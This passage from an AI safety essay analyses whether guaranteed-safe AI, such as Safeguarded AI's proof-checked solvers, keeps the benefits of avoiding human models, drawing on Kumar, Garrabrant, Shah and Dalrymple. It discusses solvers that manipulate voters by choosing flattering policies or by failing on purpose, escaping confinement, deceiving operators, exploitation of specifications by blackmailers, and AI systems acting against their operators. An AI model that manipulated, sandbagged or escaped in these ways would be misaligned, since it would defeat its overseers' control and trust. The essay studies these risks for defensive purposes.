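In the 2022 plan, a bargaining solver selects among the policies using random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify, so nobody can rig the draw. But the draw includes only the policies that the planner has found, and a fair draw won't help if they all flatter the voters. People could instead write a tie-breaking rule into the specification, such as "the timetable with the least total noise", and require a proof that no acceptable timetable does better. That would leave the solver much less freedom,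 but the proof would be harder to find.

A solver can also influence people by failing. Suppose it finds no timetable that meets a limit of 45 decibels but returns a certified one for 50 within the hour. The residents may conclude that 45 is impossible and accept 50, although a failed search doesn't prove that. Asking for a certificate of impossibility, or trying an unrelated solver, would make it harder for the solver to influence them this way.

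### Do the audits stay independent?

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because a system that has one can tailor its designs to the people who inspect them. For proofs, confinement solves this problem better than keeping the system ignorant of people would, because a sound checker approves no false proofs, however much the solver knows about the inspectors.

A sound proof checker also removes the pressure from repeated debugging, which Kumar and Garrabrant thought would remain even without human models, because it rejects false proofs no matter how many attempts are made.

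But a certificate shows only that a transit network meets its specification. People judge whether the network is actually good when they approve the specification and again when they vote on deployment. If the solver is a frontier model, the network's appeal to voters is weaker evidence that it is good than if the solver knew nothing about people. The benefit of avoiding human models is mostly lost at the drafting stage, because some elicitors are supposed to predict what people will disapprove of. The experiments on reading specifications give little reason to think that people would notice if a drafting system used these predictions against them.

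### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Another reason was that a bug might turn information about what people want against them. Confinement protects against bugs in the solver's proofs, since a faulty proof fails the check, but not against bugs in the specification. If an engineer typed ">" instead of "<" in Dalrymple's harm formula, it would require the controller to have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a new injury. The verifier would then reject safe controllers and certify dangerous ones.

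This mistake would probably do less damage than flipping the sign of a score that the system maximises. A controller satisfies the reversed formula as soon as its risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, and causing more injuries doesn't satisfy it any better. If a score that rewarded low numbers of injuries had its sign flipped, the system would try to cause as many as possible. A reviewer is also more likely to spot one wrong symbol in a formula than a fault in a trained network.

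Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about a bug that turns a limited task into the unlimited pursuit of some objective. A solver with this bug might try to escape from its secure environment or deceive its operators, and the proof checker has no control over either. Ignorance of people would be valuable here, because a solver that got out would first have to learn how they behave. A frontier model already has a good idea of what people overlook and how to persuade them. Confinement therefore preserves the protection against manipulation only as long as the solver can affect the world solely by submitting formal answers.

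The deployed system also starts as a copy of a frontier model, and it acts in the world directly. Its certificate limits only the effects that the specification mentions, so the system may use its knowledge of people in any way that the specification overlooks.

Outsiders may also try to blackmail a system that cares about what people want. A specification with a few limits gives them less to exploit than one that tries to satisfy everything people value, though anyone who can read it can also see what it was most meant to prevent. How the system responds depends on details that look unrelated to blackmail. If someone threatens to hurt a passenger unless the railway's controller stops a rival company's trains, the controller can refuse under Dalrymple's harm formula, because the passenger would also be hurt if it did nothing.

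But the blackmailer may make the threat only because there is a controller that can respond. The passenger would then be safe if the controller did nothing, so refusing counts as causing harm, and giving in may be the only policy that passes. Under the alternative definition from Dalrymple and colleagues, an action causes harm if another action would have led to a better outcome. This favours giving in whether or not the threat depends on the controller. So people who choose a definition of harm may also be deciding, without realising it, how the system responds to blackmail.

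### Simulated people and unexpected agents

Kumar and Garrabrant worried about mind crime because a detailed enough model of a person might itself matter morally. A world model that represents a pedestrian only by a top walking speed avoids this problem. This is an advantage because the 2022 plan includes a simulator that searches for sequences of events that end badly. If the pedestrian were a detailed simulation of a human mind, the search might put it through millions of collisions.

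The advantage does not extend to the AI systems that do the searching and drafting. If a frontier model contains anything that matters morally, the programme will run many copies of it. The same is presumably true of most other approaches, since companies train these models anyway.

Finally, a system that predicts people who pursue goals may develop parts with goals of their own. Confinement doesn't prevent this, but it limits the consequences. When asked about AI systems that pursue unintended goals in new situations, davidad replied that verification could rule out the resulting behaviour entirely, relative to the specification, whatever its cause. This is a strong reply for a deployed policy with a sound proof, but a solver with its own goals could still choose whichever acceptable policy suited them, or pretend to find none. If an elicitor had its own goals, no checker would test it.

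### The difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant conceded

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that systems without human models might be hard to use. Even if a system could prove any theorem or build objects atom by atom, giving a few people, or even everyone, access to it would not obviously produce a good future. Explicit specifications usually omit things people care about, and systems that model people may perform better.

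One commenter under their post put the objection in terms of information. An AI system could do a vast range of things, and each bit of information about what people want halves that range. The most useful systems will need many bits, and a system that has them all understands people very well.

Guaranteed-safe AI's partial answer is to supply the information one task at a time. The 1,200 bits in a railway's specification may rule out most bad railways without covering friendship or medicine. This works less well for tasks such as teaching, which depend on information about the particular student.

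Kumar and Garrabrant noted that avoiding human models requires a way to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that do not depend on people. Their condition was that people should do this alone or with systems that do not model people. An elicitor that predicts what a resident would object to breaks that condition. Safeguarded AI came closest to meeting it in its early applications, for which teams were to interview people and draft models and specifications by hand.

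Some AI help would be compatible with the condition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Suppose one draft limits average noise over the night to 45 decibels, and another limits the loudest moment to 50. A solver could return a night that is silent except for one 80-decibel train, which only the first draft allows, and a night of constant 49-decibel noise, which only the second allows. The residents can then choose one night or reject both. The solver needs only the two formulas, but people have to write the drafts and may leave something out of both.

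Kumar and Garrabrant also thought developers should decide early whether to use human models at all. They argued that it is important to model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and best not to model them if it is a bad one. Safeguarded AI makes this choice separately for each component, so its elicitors have to be very good at modelling people, because the solver will treat whatever they help people to write as the whole of what people want.

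### Garrabrant and Shah

Garrabrant discussed these questions in February 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that a very capable system would be significantly easier to make safe if it worked only on something like physics and did not model people. He thought there was a small but not negligible chance that such systems could be enough to save the world.

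His main reason had changed since 2019 and now concerned what overseers could detect by looking inside a system. He thought that with perhaps 20 years of effort, researchers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system models people in order to help them or to manipulate them. If a system is not supposed to think about people at all, overseers only have to make the easier distinction.

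Safeguarded AI loses much of this benefit when its solver starts as a frontier model. Such a model will contain concepts about people, so finding them is no cause for alarm, but overseers could still look for signs that the solver is *using* them. Finding a proof about train noise doesn't obviously require considering which residents will vote, so signs that the solver is doing so would be suspicious. Checking for this is harder than checking that the system has no such concepts, but it may be easier than judging whether a drafting assistant is considering the residents for honest reasons.

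Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models also rules out having people oversee how an AI system reasons. If people give feedback on its reasoning, the system will probably learn about them in order to satisfy them. He thought this kind of oversight could make AI much safer.

The two agreed that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, while feedback on reasoning carries a lot of information about them. Shah guessed that overseeing a physics system's reasoning would give it ten times as much information about people, though he said he had made up the number. For a sales system, he thought the increase would be closer to 1%, because the task already requires so much information about people.

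A proof checker gives feedback only on results, and no person has to be involved. Developers can therefore train a solver on proofs without teaching it anything about its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly suggested in 2019 that some techniques based on human feedback might work without human models if an independent algorithm provided the feedback.

Confinement also avoids most of Shah's objection, because it does not require the solver to stay ignorant. People can watch a frontier model search for proofs and correct its reasoning without weakening the checker. They should avoid rewarding the solver for reasoning that looks good to them, since that would teach it about their judgement, and it could use that knowledge wherever the checker leaves it a choice.

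Shah also doubted that a system would stay ignorant of people. He thought a system that did only science and engineering would be the lower-risk option if it were somewhat smarter than people, but that a far more capable one with goals of its own might want resources, learn about people very quickly to get them, and then act against its operators. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever. A sound checker would still reject false proofs after the solver had learned about people, but it would protect no better than ignorance does in Shah's scenario, where the system acts outside its assigned channel.

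Garrabrant also saw a risk in avoiding human models. A system that cannot learn from people how to reason has to discover how through something like evolution, which may produce alien reasoning or unexpected agents. He regarded this and the danger of manipulation as different kinds of risk and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought methods that rely on human oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work as methods that avoid human models, and would not have put resources into the latter.

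Shah and Dalrymple were closer on which tasks to give AI. Shah favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, because how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis makes a similar choice for a different reason. It focuses on applications where reliability is essential, such as electricity grids, and contrasts them with entertainment, media, advertising and sales.
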